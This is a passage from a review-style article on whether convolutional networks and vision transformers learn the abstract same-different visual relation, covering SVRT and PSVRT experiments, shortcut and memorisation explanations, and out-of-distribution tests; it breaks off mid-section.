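# Learning the Same-Different Relation in Deep Vision Networks

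## The same-different task and what an abstract solution would be

The same-different task tests visual reasoning by having a person, animal or machine view two objects and judge whether they are the same. In computer vision, both objects usually appear in one image, which a neural network must classify as "same" or "different". Honeybees and ducklings can learn to make this judgement, but many early neural networks could not. Researchers still argue about what later, more successful networks have learnt.

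Two example images each show two squiggles on a white square. A squiggle is a closed black outline that a computer program draws at random. In the first image, the squiggles are copies of each other in different places, so the correct label is "same". In the second, the squiggles have different outlines, so the correct label is "different".

The first image's label does not depend on any particular bump, loop or corner. Replacing both squiggles with two copies of another moves nearly every black pixel but leaves the label unchanged. Replacing only one of them with a different squiggle changes the label, even though the other squiggle has not changed. Any squiggle can appear in either class, so detecting a particular squiggle does not help a network choose the label. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, calls this the simplest question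 about an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

Most image classification is a different kind of task from same-different judgement. A network can recognise a flute because flutes look alike. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, call this a perceptual concept and contrast it with a relational concept, which applies only to two or more things at once. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a network doing the same-different task must describe each object separately and then decide by comparing the two descriptions.

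### Two versions of the task

Many experiments use squiggles from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 image-classification problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) describes the positive images in SVRT's first problem as containing two items that are the same up to translation, meaning that one could slide onto the other without turning or stretching. This two-object version is also called the discrimination task.

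Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) adds a step to the same-different task, because the label depends on whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) put a "display" pair in the top left corner of each image and a "sample" pair anywhere else.

Suppose the display pair is a red circle and a blue square, and the sample pair is a green star and a yellow triangle. The objects within each pair differ, so both intermediate judgements are "different". Because the two judgements agree, the correct final answer is "same", even though no two objects in the image match. If a second green star replaces the yellow triangle, the judgement for the sample pair becomes "same", the two judgements disagree, and the final answer becomes "different".

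In the discrimination task, a network can output the result of its comparison immediately. In RMTS, it must use that result in a further comparison, so it needs an internal state that represents "same" or "different" regardless of the objects. This makes RMTS harder (children under six and many animals struggle with it) and more informative about whether a network represents the relation itself.

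### How the networks process an image

Most of this research uses two families of network. One is the convolutional network (CNN), which applies filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights, say four by four. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this with the same weights across the rest of the image, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, so units in deep layers respond to large and complex patterns. The network learns the weights during training.

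*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer (ViT) design that divides an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. An image 224 pixels square with P = 16 gives 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and a learned linear map turns the list into a vector called a token. The network then adds a learned vector to each token to mark the patch's position, and puts an extra token, the classification token, at the start of the sequence. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size that most same-different studies use. Each layer adds its output to each token's running vector, known as the residual stream. A final classifier produces the label from the classification token.

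Tokens exchange information through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer. An attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the inner product of i's query with the key of every token j, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

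Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if the query is (2, 0) and the two keys are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the inner products are 4 and 0. After we divide these by √2 and apply the exponential, the first token gets about 94 per cent of the weight and the second about 6 per cent.

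Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and transformers differ in two ways that matter for comparing objects. First, a convolutional filter multiplies pixels by stored weights, whereas an attention score multiplies a vector from one part of the image by a vector from another part, so the score can directly measure how well the two parts match. Whether a trained network uses it this way is an empirical question. Second, one attention layer connects every pair of positions, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, while a CNN with small filters needs a stack of layers to combine information from two distant objects.

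### Training, testing and scores

Training requires images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A network trained from scratch begins with random weights. Alternatively, researchers can pretrain a network on a large general collection of images, then fine-tune it on the task of interest. To fine-tune it, they replace its final classifier with a new one that has the classes they need, and continue training.

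Studies differ in the kind of pretraining they use. ImageNet pretraining uses photographs with category labels, CLIP pretraining matches images to their captions, and DINOv2 pretraining uses images alone. CLIP's training set held 400 million images, far more than the 6,400 in the fine-tuning sets used by Lepori and colleagues.

The meaning of a test score depends on how the test images relate to the training images. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,600 objects of each of four kinds: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They split each kind into separate sets of 1,200 objects for training, 300 for validation (checking progress and choosing settings) and 100 for the final test. If a network is trained on squiggles, testing it on unfamiliar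 squiggles is an in-distribution test, and testing it on photographs is an out-of-distribution test.

Compositional generalisation lies between the two. Lepori and colleagues made objects from 16 shapes and 16 colours, giving 256 possible combinations. In one experiment, they trained the network on 32 of these, with each shape appearing in only two colours, and then tested it on new combinations of the same shapes and colours.

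Half the images in these sets are "same", so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent. With 6,400 test images, luck alone will rarely shift a guesser's accuracy by much more than one percentage point. Some studies instead report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" image, and chance is 0.5. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold the network uses to separate the two answers. On one set of test images, pairs of connected circles, a transformer of Tartaglini and colleagues answered "same" 99.95 per cent of the time, so its accuracy was about 50 per cent. Yet its average score was 4.0 for the "same" images and 3.2 for the "different" ones, and its AUC was well above chance. The network had picked up a real difference between the classes,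 but its threshold for answering "same" was too low.

### Three solutions that agree on the training images

One way a network can label every training image correctly is to memorise the training images or object pairs with their labels, which gives it no basis for labelling anything else. The Base-size ViT has enough capacity to do this, with 86 million adjustable weights to fit to a few thousand images. A network that has memorised its training set can be detected by testing it on new objects of the same kind, such as unfamiliar squiggles, where its accuracy falls to chance. Memorisation also shows up during training. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained networks from scratch on squiggles, the training loss went to zero while accuracy on the validation squiggles stayed flat.

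However, the test objects must be ones the network did not see in training. Lepori and colleagues trained one network on all 256 combinations, so its ordinary test set contained no new objects. Two such objects can be the same in only 256 ways, so a network could in principle pass by memorising those 256 pairs. Tests with unseen combinations, and with wholly new shapes and colours, are therefore stronger evidence of an abstract solution.

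A shortcut, a rule that gets the training images right by comparing only some features of the objects, is harder to catch. In the coloured shapes of Tartaglini and colleagues, two "same" objects match in colour, texture and shape, and two "different" objects differ in all three. A network that compares only colour will therefore score perfectly, even on unfamiliar objects. Test images in which some features match and others differ can expose this shortcut. Colour, texture and shape can match or differ in eight combinations, and only the one in which all three match is "same" in the intended sense, but a pure colour rule outputs "same" for four. Removing colour from the test images also exposes the shortcut, because the rule then has nothing to compare.

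If two "same" objects are exact copies, a network might compare only a small patch, or even one pixel, at the same place in each. To prevent this, Lepori and colleagues sampled every pixel's colour values randomly around the colour's average, separately for each object, so that two red squares never have identical pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 1,024 photorealistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, where rotation and lighting make the two views of one object differ.

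Another pixel shortcut depends on position. Ricci and colleagues suggest that CNNs may learn "subtraction templates", filters with one positive and one negative region. If identical objects fall in the two regions, they cancel out. Such a template works for objects the network has never seen, so a test with new squiggles would not reveal it. But each template works for only one relative placement of the two objects, so the network needs a separate template for every placement. Test images with placements missing from the training set therefore expose the shortcut. Larger images allow many more placements, which should make the strategy much harder to learn.

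Most researchers use "abstract solution" to mean a general comparison. The network forms a representation of each object, u and v, and applies one operation that returns "same" whenever u and v match, regardless of what the objects are. Lepori and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which the operation would still work if arbitrary vectors replaced the shapes and colours. A network with this solution should pass every test above, provided it can pick out the objects. Any failures should come from perception, for example when objects overlap or differ too slightly for the network's representations to capture the difference.

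That proviso makes the general comparison hard to refute, because a defender can blame almost any failure on perception. It's also hard to confirm from behaviour, since a network could pass any finite set of test images by using a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Both problems are reasons to intervene on the network's internal states as well as count its right answers.

A network could also measure how similar u and v are and output "same" whenever the similarity passes a threshold. On random squiggles, which seldom resemble each other closely, this rule gives the same labels as an exact comparison. But it also outputs "same" for different objects that look enough alike, such as two rectangles with slightly different proportions.

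### What counts as "same"

The experiments define "same" in different ways. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for neural networks, defines it as identical apart from location. The work that *SpatialSim* summarises usually lets the two shapes differ in size as well. For Tartaglini and colleagues, "same" in the main experiments means identical pixel for pixel, but in their photorealistic images it means the same three-dimensional object, possibly rotated. For Lepori and colleagues, it means the same shape and colour, with different pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues also mention, but set aside, a broader definition that would count two photographs of different parrots as "same" because they show one species. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) comes closer to this definition when it ties sameness to the abstract concepts that objects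 present rather than to their pixels.

These choices can reverse a label. In problem 20 of SVRT, two shapes belong to the positive class when one is the mirror image of the other. In several test sets that Puebla and Bowers published in 2022, a shape and its mirror image count as "different". A network that ignores left-right orientation would do well on problem 20 and poorly on mirrored pairs in those test sets, even though it computes the same thing in both cases. Pretraining often includes mirrored copies of each image, so a network could plausibly learn to ignore orientation. A wrong answer therefore counts against a network's grasp of the relation only if its training examples were enough to determine which relation was meant.

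*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) extends "same" further, to the number of objects. It tests vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on samples that match only in number, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. Three leading models had performed at ceiling on relations defined by patterns of colour and size, but all three fell below ceiling on sameness of number.

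## Why convolutional networks trained from scratch failed

People learn the rule of SVRT problem 1, the two-squiggle task, from a few images, and a fairly simple program from 2011 learned it from thousands. The CNNs that researchers tried over the next seven years barely learned it, even from a million images.

### The early record

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes the SVRT, a test designed to isolate abstract reasoning. The images are black and white, 128 pixels square, with no texture, shading or familiar objects. Twenty people worked through the 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, chose a category, learned whether they were right, and could look back at the images they had already categorized. Seven right answers in a row counted as success, and 35 images without such a run counted as failure. Nineteen of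 the 20 learned problem 1, after an average of about three images.

The best program in that study used boosting, which adds up the weighted votes of 1,000 simple tests, each comparing one measurement of the image with a threshold. After training on 10,000 images, the program mislabelled 43 per cent of new images in problem 1 when its only measurements were counts of black pixels in rectangles. Adding statistics about edges cut the error to 13 per cent. Adding Fourier and wavelet coefficients, which describe repeating patterns in an image, cut it to 1.6 per cent.

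Some of boosting's successes came from rules other than the intended ones. In problem 8, for example, a small shape lies inside a large one in one category and outside it in the other. Fleuret and colleagues found that a single threshold on how widely the black pixels are spread gives the right label 91 per cent of the time.

According to *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018), Gülçehre and Bengio showed in *Knowledge Matters* (2013) that CNNs fail on a same-different task with simple binary figures. Gülçehre and Bengio did get a multi-layer perceptron, a plain network without convolution, to learn the task, but only by carefully engineering its training schedule. This suggests that a network can fail at the task and still be able to represent the answer.

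Kim and colleagues cite *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2015) and work by Stabinger's group for the finding that variants of two CNNs, LeNet and AlexNet, solved only a handful of the SVRT problems.

*25 years of CNNs* (Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater, 2016) examined how much 25 years of progress had helped networks recognise abstract classes of image. It compared LeNet, an early design with about 61,000 weights, with GoogLeNet, a newer one with about 7 million. In their 2021 review, Stabinger and colleagues report that LeNet scored 57 per cent on problem 1 and GoogLeNet 50 per cent, though both did very well on most problems about position. LeNet was trained from scratch, but GoogLeNet was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so its failure shows that pretraining did not always help.

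Problems 6, 16 and 17 were exceptions. They seem to require comparing shapes, yet at least one of the two networks scored 86 per cent or more on each. Stabinger and colleagues traced these scores to other information in the images, which let the networks choose the right label without comparing shapes.

### Nine networks on 23 problems

These studies each tested only a few networks, so a poor choice of design could have explained the failures. Kim and colleagues therefore trained nine CNNs on every SVRT problem. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers, and their first-layer filters were two, four or six pixels wide. For each problem, they generated a million training images and a million test images and reported the best network's score.

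Even the best networks did worse on every same-different problem than on any spatial problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four same-different problems, then three spatial ones. Stabinger and colleagues collected the scores, reading the nine CNNs' scores off a published graph and estimating the human scores from the 2011 experiment.

| Problem | What marks the positive class | Boosting | LeNet | GoogLeNet | Best of nine CNNs | People |
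|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two identical shapes | 98 | 57 | 50 | 62 | 98 |
| 7 | Six shapes in three identical pairs, not two identical triples | 76 | 53 | 50 | 57 | 90 |
| 20 | Two shapes that mirror each other | 70 | 55 | 50 | 56 | 98 |
| 21 | Two shapes that match after moving, scaling and turning | 50 | 51 | 51 | 59 | 83 |
| 2 | Small shape near the centre of a large one | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
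| 4 | Small shape inside a large one | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | Largest of three shapes in the middle | 68 | 93 | 100 | 89 | 93 |

The gap is specific to the CNNs and doesn't show that same-different problems are harder in general. People find both kinds of problem easy, and boosting did much better on problem 1 than on problem 9.

The best and worst of the nine CNNs differed by less than 10 per cent in final accuracy on spatial problems. On same-different problems, however, deeper networks did significantly better, which Kim and colleagues took as a sign that these problems demand more capacity.

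### Changing the images but not the rule

The SVRT cannot show why the gap exists. Its problems differ in the number, size and placement of their shapes as well as in their rules, and its squiggle generator provides no measure of how much the images vary. Kim and colleagues built the parametric SVRT (PSVRT) to fix both faults. Each PSVRT image contains small square patterns of random binary pixels, scattered on a blank background.

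Two problems use the same images. In the same-different problem, the label is "same" if at least two of the patterns are identical. In the spatial problem, the label depends on whether the line joining the patterns is closer to horizontal or to vertical. Because the images are the same, any difference in difficulty must come from the labeling rule.

The researchers first found a CNN with four convolutional layers that could learn both problems when the image was 60 pixels wide and held two patterns, each four pixels wide. They then varied one setting at a time: the width of the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels, the width of the image from 30 to 180 pixels, and the number of patterns from 2 to 6. They centered each image in a blank field 180 pixels wide so that the network never had to change.

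For each setting, they trained the CNN ten times from different random weights, on 20 million images each time. They used no separate test set. The program kept generating new images, so accuracy during training measured how well the network handled images it had not seen.

As the images become more varied, a network that stores examples should do worse, while one that learns the rule should be largely unaffected.

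On the spatial problem, every run at every setting approached 100 per cent accuracy almost at once. On the same-different problem, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a while and then jumped, or never jumped. Kim and colleagues summarised each run by the area under its learning curve, or its average accuracy over training, so a run that never learned scored 0.5.

Image size had the largest effect. As images grew, successful runs ended at lower accuracy and more runs failed. Above a width of 60 pixels, more than half the runs never did better than chance. Adding more patterns also lowered the final accuracy, but the researchers report no similar rise in failed runs. Across the two manipulations, the area under the curve for successful runs fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. Making the patterns larger had no visible effect.

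Larger networks did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried one network with twice as many filters and another with twice as many convolutional layers. Both generally reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they also more often failed to learn.

The CNN did best on the smallest images, which is evidence against another possible cause, pooling. Pooling merges neighbouring values and so loses fine detail. If this loss had caused the failure, larger images should have helped, because their patterns tend to lie farther apart.

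### Why a weighted sum cannot detect equality

Some algebra shows why the same-different rule is awkward for a network built from filters. Suppose two items always appear in the same two places, one on the left and one on the right. A linear score multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If w₁ holds the weights for the left place, w₂ those for the right place, and c is a constant, the score for item a on the left and item b on the right is

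s(a, b) = w₁ · a + w₂ · b + c

Now take the two "same" images that a and b can form, and add their scores:

s(a, a) + s(b, b) = w₁ · a + w₂ · a + w₁ · b + w₂ · b + 2c = s(a, b) + s(b, a)

The two "same" images and the two "different" images have equal total scores. If both "same" scores were above a threshold t and both "different" scores were at or below it, the "same" total would be more than 2t and the "different" total at most 2t. The totals are equal, so no such threshold exists. The same argument applies if the "different" scores are the ones above t.

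In the smallest example, each image has two pixels, black is 1, white is −1, and both weights are 0.5. Two black pixels score 1, two white pixels score −1, and a mixed pair scores 0. The "different" images score between the two "same" images, so no single threshold separates them.

Neither more training images nor better descriptions of the individual items can make a linear score work. If we replace w₁ · a with any function of the left item and w₂ · b with any function of the right item, the scores of the two "same" pairs that any two items form still add up to the same total as the scores of the two "different" pairs. A network must therefore combine information from both items and then apply a nonlinear step to the combination.

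CNNs can compute whether two items are the same. The networks of Kim and colleagues pass each weighted sum through a function that keeps positive values and turns negative values into zero. If one unit computes max(0, a − b) for a pair of pixels and another computes max(0, b − a), their outputs add up to the absolute difference, which is zero only when the pixels match. Comparing whole items takes two such units for each pair of corresponding pixels, or 18 units for 3×3-pixel patterns and 32 for 4×4-pixel patterns. This works for every pattern, including ones the network has never seen.

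The algebra also explains the boosting result of 2011. The strength of a Fourier coefficient is computed by squaring, so it includes products of pixels from one squiggle with pixels from the other. When one squiggle is a copy of the other, these strengths form regular stripes. Computing them therefore did much of the comparison before boosting started to learn. Stabinger and colleagues make the same objection to a later system that used Fourier strengths to solve problem 1 from only 20 training images.

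### What the networks may have stored

A network can also fit its training images without comparing the two items. Suppose again that the items are in two fixed positions and that every pixel is 1 or −1. If a unit's weights equal the pixels of one training image, its weighted sum is the number of pixels for that image and at least 2 lower for any other, so a suitable threshold makes the unit respond only to that image. With enough of these units, a network can label any finite set of images correctly.

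Even for one pair of fixed places, the number of units soon becomes impractically large as patterns grow. A square pattern 3 pixels wide has 9 binary pixels, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and 512 ways for two of them to be the same. That number rises to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 at 4 pixels wide, more than 33 million at 5, and about 563 trillion at 7.

These counts are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' statement that CNNs solve same-different tasks by "rote memorization", which readers could easily take to mean memorising objects. About 10 million of the 20 million training images in a run were "same" images, enough to show each pattern of width 4 about 150 times, but most patterns of width 5 would never appear in a matching pair. A network that memorised patterns should therefore have learned far less well at width 5 than at width 4, yet learning was just as good at width 7.

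So the CNNs can't have been memorising the patterns. Kim and colleagues, like Ricci and colleagues, suggest that they instead stored a separate subtraction template for each relative placement of the two items. The units in the last part form an exact template of this kind.

A CNN slides its filters across the image, so one template can match a pair wherever it appears. But two patterns of width 4, with at least one blank pixel between them, can still be placed relative to each other in 1,364 ways in an image 30 pixels wide, 6,344 ways in one 60 pixels wide, and 62,264 ways in one 180 pixels wide. This fits the two clearest results, that larger images hurt learning and larger patterns did not.

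The template explanation fits the third result less well. One matching pair makes an image "same", so a template should work regardless of how many other patterns are present. Kim and colleagues also say that their number should have a negligible effect, but accuracy fell as they added patterns. They call the effect comparatively weak, which may be fair. Six patterns form 15 pairs, and the mismatched pairs could plausibly obscure the signal from a matching one. Still, the templates are a working hypothesis that the researchers inferred from learning curves.

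### Giving the network separate objects

If the difficulty comes from how the objects are arranged, a network that processes each object separately should not have it. Kim and colleagues tested this with two designs.

Santoro and colleagues introduced the relation network in 2017. It takes the features that a CNN computes at each position in the image, passes every pair of positions through the same small network, adds up the outputs, and classifies the total. This builds in pairwise comparison, as many later designs do in other ways. But a position may cover half an object, two objects or only background, rather than one whole object.

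The relation network had done well on sort-of-CLEVR, an image set whose items come in two shapes and six colours. Kim and colleagues trained it to judge whether two items matched in both colour and shape, and left one of the 12 colour-shape combinations out of the training images. For example, the network might see cyan circles and green squares but no cyan squares. They repeated this for each combination. Training accuracy passed 80 per cent within 50,000 examples and levelled off at around 90 per cent, while accuracy on images with the missing combination stayed at chance.

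This is a clear failure of compositional generalisation, but the test is harsh. With 11 items in the training set, there are only 11 ways for two items to be the same, so the network can easily memorise them, and nothing in the training discourages this. The result doesn't show what the same network would learn from a thousand different objects.

The PSVRT avoids this weakness because it has so many patterns. The relation network did no better on it than the ordinary CNNs. Learning got worse as the images got larger, and it failed in all ten runs when they were 180 pixels wide.

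The other design was a Siamese network, made of two copies of one CNN. Kim and colleagues split each PSVRT image into two images, each containing one item in its original position. Each copy of the CNN processed one of these images, and a shared classifier received both outputs. This network learned the same-different problem within 5 million examples at every image size, with barely any strain. In informal tests, even versions with a single convolutional layer learned much faster than the ordinary CNN.

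The Siamese network did far better than the ordinary CNN, even though each of its copies had the same convolutional design. But the experimenters had separated the objects for it by hand, while the ordinary CNN had to find the objects and keep their features apart by itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and present the Siamese network only as a proof of concept.

### A replication with a larger network

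The networks of 2018 were small by later standards. In 2023, Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether a modern CNN would do better, using ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 23 million weights. They started from random weights, tried many training settings, and used the best settings to train the network five times on 6,400 squiggle images. The training loss fell to zero, but the median accuracy on new squiggles was 49.8 per cent.

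Memorising the training images explains both numbers, and 6,400 images are few enough to memorise. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the same images also failed, scoring 51.7 per cent.

Other objects gave a different result. The same ResNet-50, again trained from random weights, scored 69 per cent on new handwritten characters, 83 per cent on coloured and textured shapes, and 80 per cent on photographs of objects. The score for shapes needs some caution because that set has only 16 distinct outlines, all of which could have appeared in training. But memorised outlines can't explain why the network trained on those shapes also scored 83 per cent on the photographs, though it scored 51 per cent on squiggles.

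The claim that CNNs trained from scratch cannot learn the same-different relation is therefore too strong. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed that these networks fail on squiggles, the objects that most earlier studies used. On richer objects, what the networks learn carries over to new examples, though far from perfectly.

### Capacity, training or feedback

Kim and colleagues argued that same-different problems quickly exceed what feedforward networks in general can represent, because the number of templates required grows too fast. In these networks, signals pass from input to output without looping back. In their account, brains avoid this problem by building each comparison when they need it. Attention picks out one object and then the other, perceptual grouping binds each object's features together, and working memory holds the results. These processes presumably rely on feedback from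 later stages of processing to earlier ones.

They support this with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. The first feedforward sweep through the visual system seems too coarse to locate objects, even when it is enough to recognise them, and judging the spatial relation between two objects in a cluttered scene seems to require attention. People also learned problem 20 from an average of about six images, while the best CNN was still close to chance after a million.

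Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that other researchers came to cite this earlier work for the broader claim that feedforward networks cannot learn same-different relations. Both Funke's group and Messina's contradicted that claim by getting pretrained CNNs to pass same-different tests on new squiggles.

The more careful version also has a gap, because the Siamese network is itself feedforward. Its success shows that separating the objects is enough to make the problem easy, but not that the separation has to come from feedback.

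The argument that the CNNs lacked capacity is even weaker, because larger CNNs failed more often than smaller ones. The same network at the same setting also learned from some random starting weights but not from others. This seems more like a difficulty in finding a solution than a lack of capacity to represent one. Gülçehre and Bengio's success with a special training schedule also fits this interpretation.

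More recent work has strengthened the case that training was to blame. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) reports that CNN architectures that fail to generalise the relation under conventional training succeed when trained by meta-learning, which explicitly encourages generalisation across tasks. For those networks, at least, a lack of feedback was not the obstacle. Feedback could still be how animals solve the problem, and could still be what lets a duckling learn from one example.

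## Convolutional networks that pass on familiar shapes and fail on new ones

In 2021, two research groups reported that larger CNNs could solve same-different problems that smaller ones had failed, even with squiggles that were not in their training data. *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) then tested such networks on shapes drawn in other styles, and the networks often failed even though the rule was the same.

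### Larger networks solve the squiggle problems

Funke and colleagues pointed out that Kim and colleagues' CNNs had at most six layers, far fewer than is usual for object recognition. They instead used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned the whole network on one SVRT problem at a time, using 28,000 training images and 11,200 new test images. Accuracy was above 90 per cent on all 23 problems.

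Two further experiments suggest that ResNet-50 depended more on the number of distinct training images and on its starting weights for same-different problems than for spatial ones. In one, Funke and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 or 100 images but repeated them so that the network still processed 280,000 in total. Accuracy fell faster on same-different problems than on spatial ones. In the other, they started from random weights. Accuracy fell little on all but one of the spatial problems and more on the same-different ones. The gap that Kim and colleagues had found therefore remained, though the network no longer failed on same-different problems. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the computational demands underlying visual reasoning*, also found that problem type accounted for much of the variation in performance across the SVRT.

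Funke and colleagues warn against interpreting the gap at 1,000 images as a difference between networks and people. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task, and a human visual system that started from scratch might show the same gap.

Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the Same-Different Task with Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead used 400,000 training images and no pretrained weights. Three newer designs (ResNet, DenseNet and the biologically inspired CorNet-S) learned the same-different problems, while two older ones, AlexNet and VGG, struggled. According to Stabinger and colleagues, ResNet and CorNet-S both scored above 95 per cent on problems 1, 5, 20 and 21 in the group's first report, in 2019. Both networks did better than people had done on problem 21.

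The table sets these results beside the earlier failures.

| Study | Network | Starting weights | Training images | Accuracy on new squiggles (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Best of nine small CNNs | Random | 1,000,000 | 62 |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Random | 6,400 | 50 |
| Messina and colleagues | ResNet, CorNet-S | Random | 400,000 | Above 95 |
| Funke and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 28,000 | Above 90 |

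These results are compatible. The small CNNs failed even with a million images. Large networks starting from random weights failed with 6,400 images but passed with 400,000, and pretrained ones passed with 28,000 or fewer. The groups also used different training settings, so the table can't show exactly how much each factor contributed. But the 400,000-image result shows that a CNN can learn to label new squiggles correctly without pretraining.

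*Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021), from Stabinger's group, attributes the high scores on the SVRT partly to the images, in which two different squiggles seldom resemble each other even coarsely. A network could therefore pass by comparing rough outlines. The group found that ResNet did poorly on a more tightly controlled task modelled on the PSVRT.

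### Training on only twenty shapes

The 2021 networks learned from thousands of different squiggles. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker and colleagues (2023) used only 20 shapes with smooth, blob-like outlines. They placed pairs of shapes at random positions and sizes in 20,000 images, trained networks on 80 per cent of the images and kept the rest for validation.

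An AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet reached 82 per cent accuracy on the validation images, which contained the 20 training shapes in new arrangements. On new shapes from the same generator, it scored 58 per cent, but that test had only 60 images, so guessing could easily have produced that score. On pairs of rectangles, which counted as "same" if their proportions matched, the network answered "same" every time and scored 50 per cent.

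Six students who learned from 150 of the training images answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time after the first 50 images. They did about as well on the new shapes and the rectangles.

ResNet-50 did even worse than AlexNet here. Despite ImageNet pretraining, it was at chance on the validation images after ten passes through the training set and reached only 56 per cent after 70. This seems to conflict with the results of Funke and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 successfully. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may explain the difference. Baker and colleagues started at 0.001, more than three times the highest rate that Funke and colleagues tried with pretrained weights, and this may have destroyed useful features. The size changes may also have made the task harder. Whatever the cause, one failed training run is weak evidence about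 what an architecture can learn.

AlexNet's result is easier to interpret, because 20 matching pairs are few enough to memorise.

### Changing the drawing style

Puebla and Bowers accepted that ResNet could learn the squiggle task. They objected that the same program generated both the training and test squiggles, so a network could rely on regularities specific to that program.

The researchers added a new classifier to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the classifier alone for five passes through 28,000 images from SVRT problem 1, then the whole network for ten more. They repeated this ten times and tested each trained network on new squiggles and nine other families of images, using 5,600 images per family. In every family, two objects are "same" if one could slide onto the other and match it exactly.

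AUC was above 0.9 on new squiggles. The table gives approximate AUC for the other families. It includes results for a relation network, which compares every pair of image positions and was built on top of ResNet-50.

| Family | Objects | How "different" objects differ | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Irregular polygons in thin outline | Unrelated shapes | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
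| Regular | Regular polygons | Unrelated shapes | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Open | Irregular polygons with a side missing | Unrelated shapes | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons with an outline two pixels wide | Unrelated shapes | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons | One is the other in displaced pieces | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Random colour | Irregular polygons with coloured outlines | Unrelated shapes | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
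| Filled | Irregular polygons in solid black | Unrelated shapes | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Lines | Two open squares joined in a winding line | Mirror images | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | A line with one or two triangular heads | Heads point the opposite way | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

Each object in the Lines family starts as two squares, each missing one side, with one open at the bottom and the other at the top. They stand side by side and join to form a single line. The square open at the bottom can be on the left or the right, and these two arrangements are mirror images.

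ResNet-50 did best on the families that look most like squiggles. Versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern, although the deepest did better on wide lines and filled shapes. Pretraining on hand-drawn sketches instead of photographs made no large difference, so unfamiliarity with line drawings is unlikely to explain the failures.

The relation network transferred better, but only when it compared positions on an 8-by-8 grid. A 4-by-4 version was often much worse. A finer grid may make it easier to represent the objects separately.

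### Richer training

Thin black squiggles offer little variety as training images, so Puebla and Bowers next trained the networks on nine of the ten families and tested them on the tenth. This helped considerably. The relation network now scored 0.8 or more on every left-out family except Lines and Arrows. ResNet-152 gained less and still scored 0.7 or below on Scrambled, Random colour, Lines and Arrows. No network did well on Lines.

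A multitask experiment tested whether the networks needed practice with the test images themselves. The networks learned to judge "same" or "different" only on squiggles, but they also learned to decide whether the lower object was to the right or left of the upper one on images from all ten families. They became almost perfect at this position task in every family. Same-different judgement improved on some families, but both ResNets still failed on Lines and Arrows, and the relation network failed on Arrows. Training the networks to name an image's family instead of judging position helped less.

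Combining the two kinds of training didn't fix the networks' poor performance on some families. After training on the squiggles and eight other new families, plus position training on everything, the networks scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on Arrows and Scrambled, and still no more than 0.7 on Lines.

Finally, Puebla and Bowers trained on both tasks with all ten families and tested on four more:

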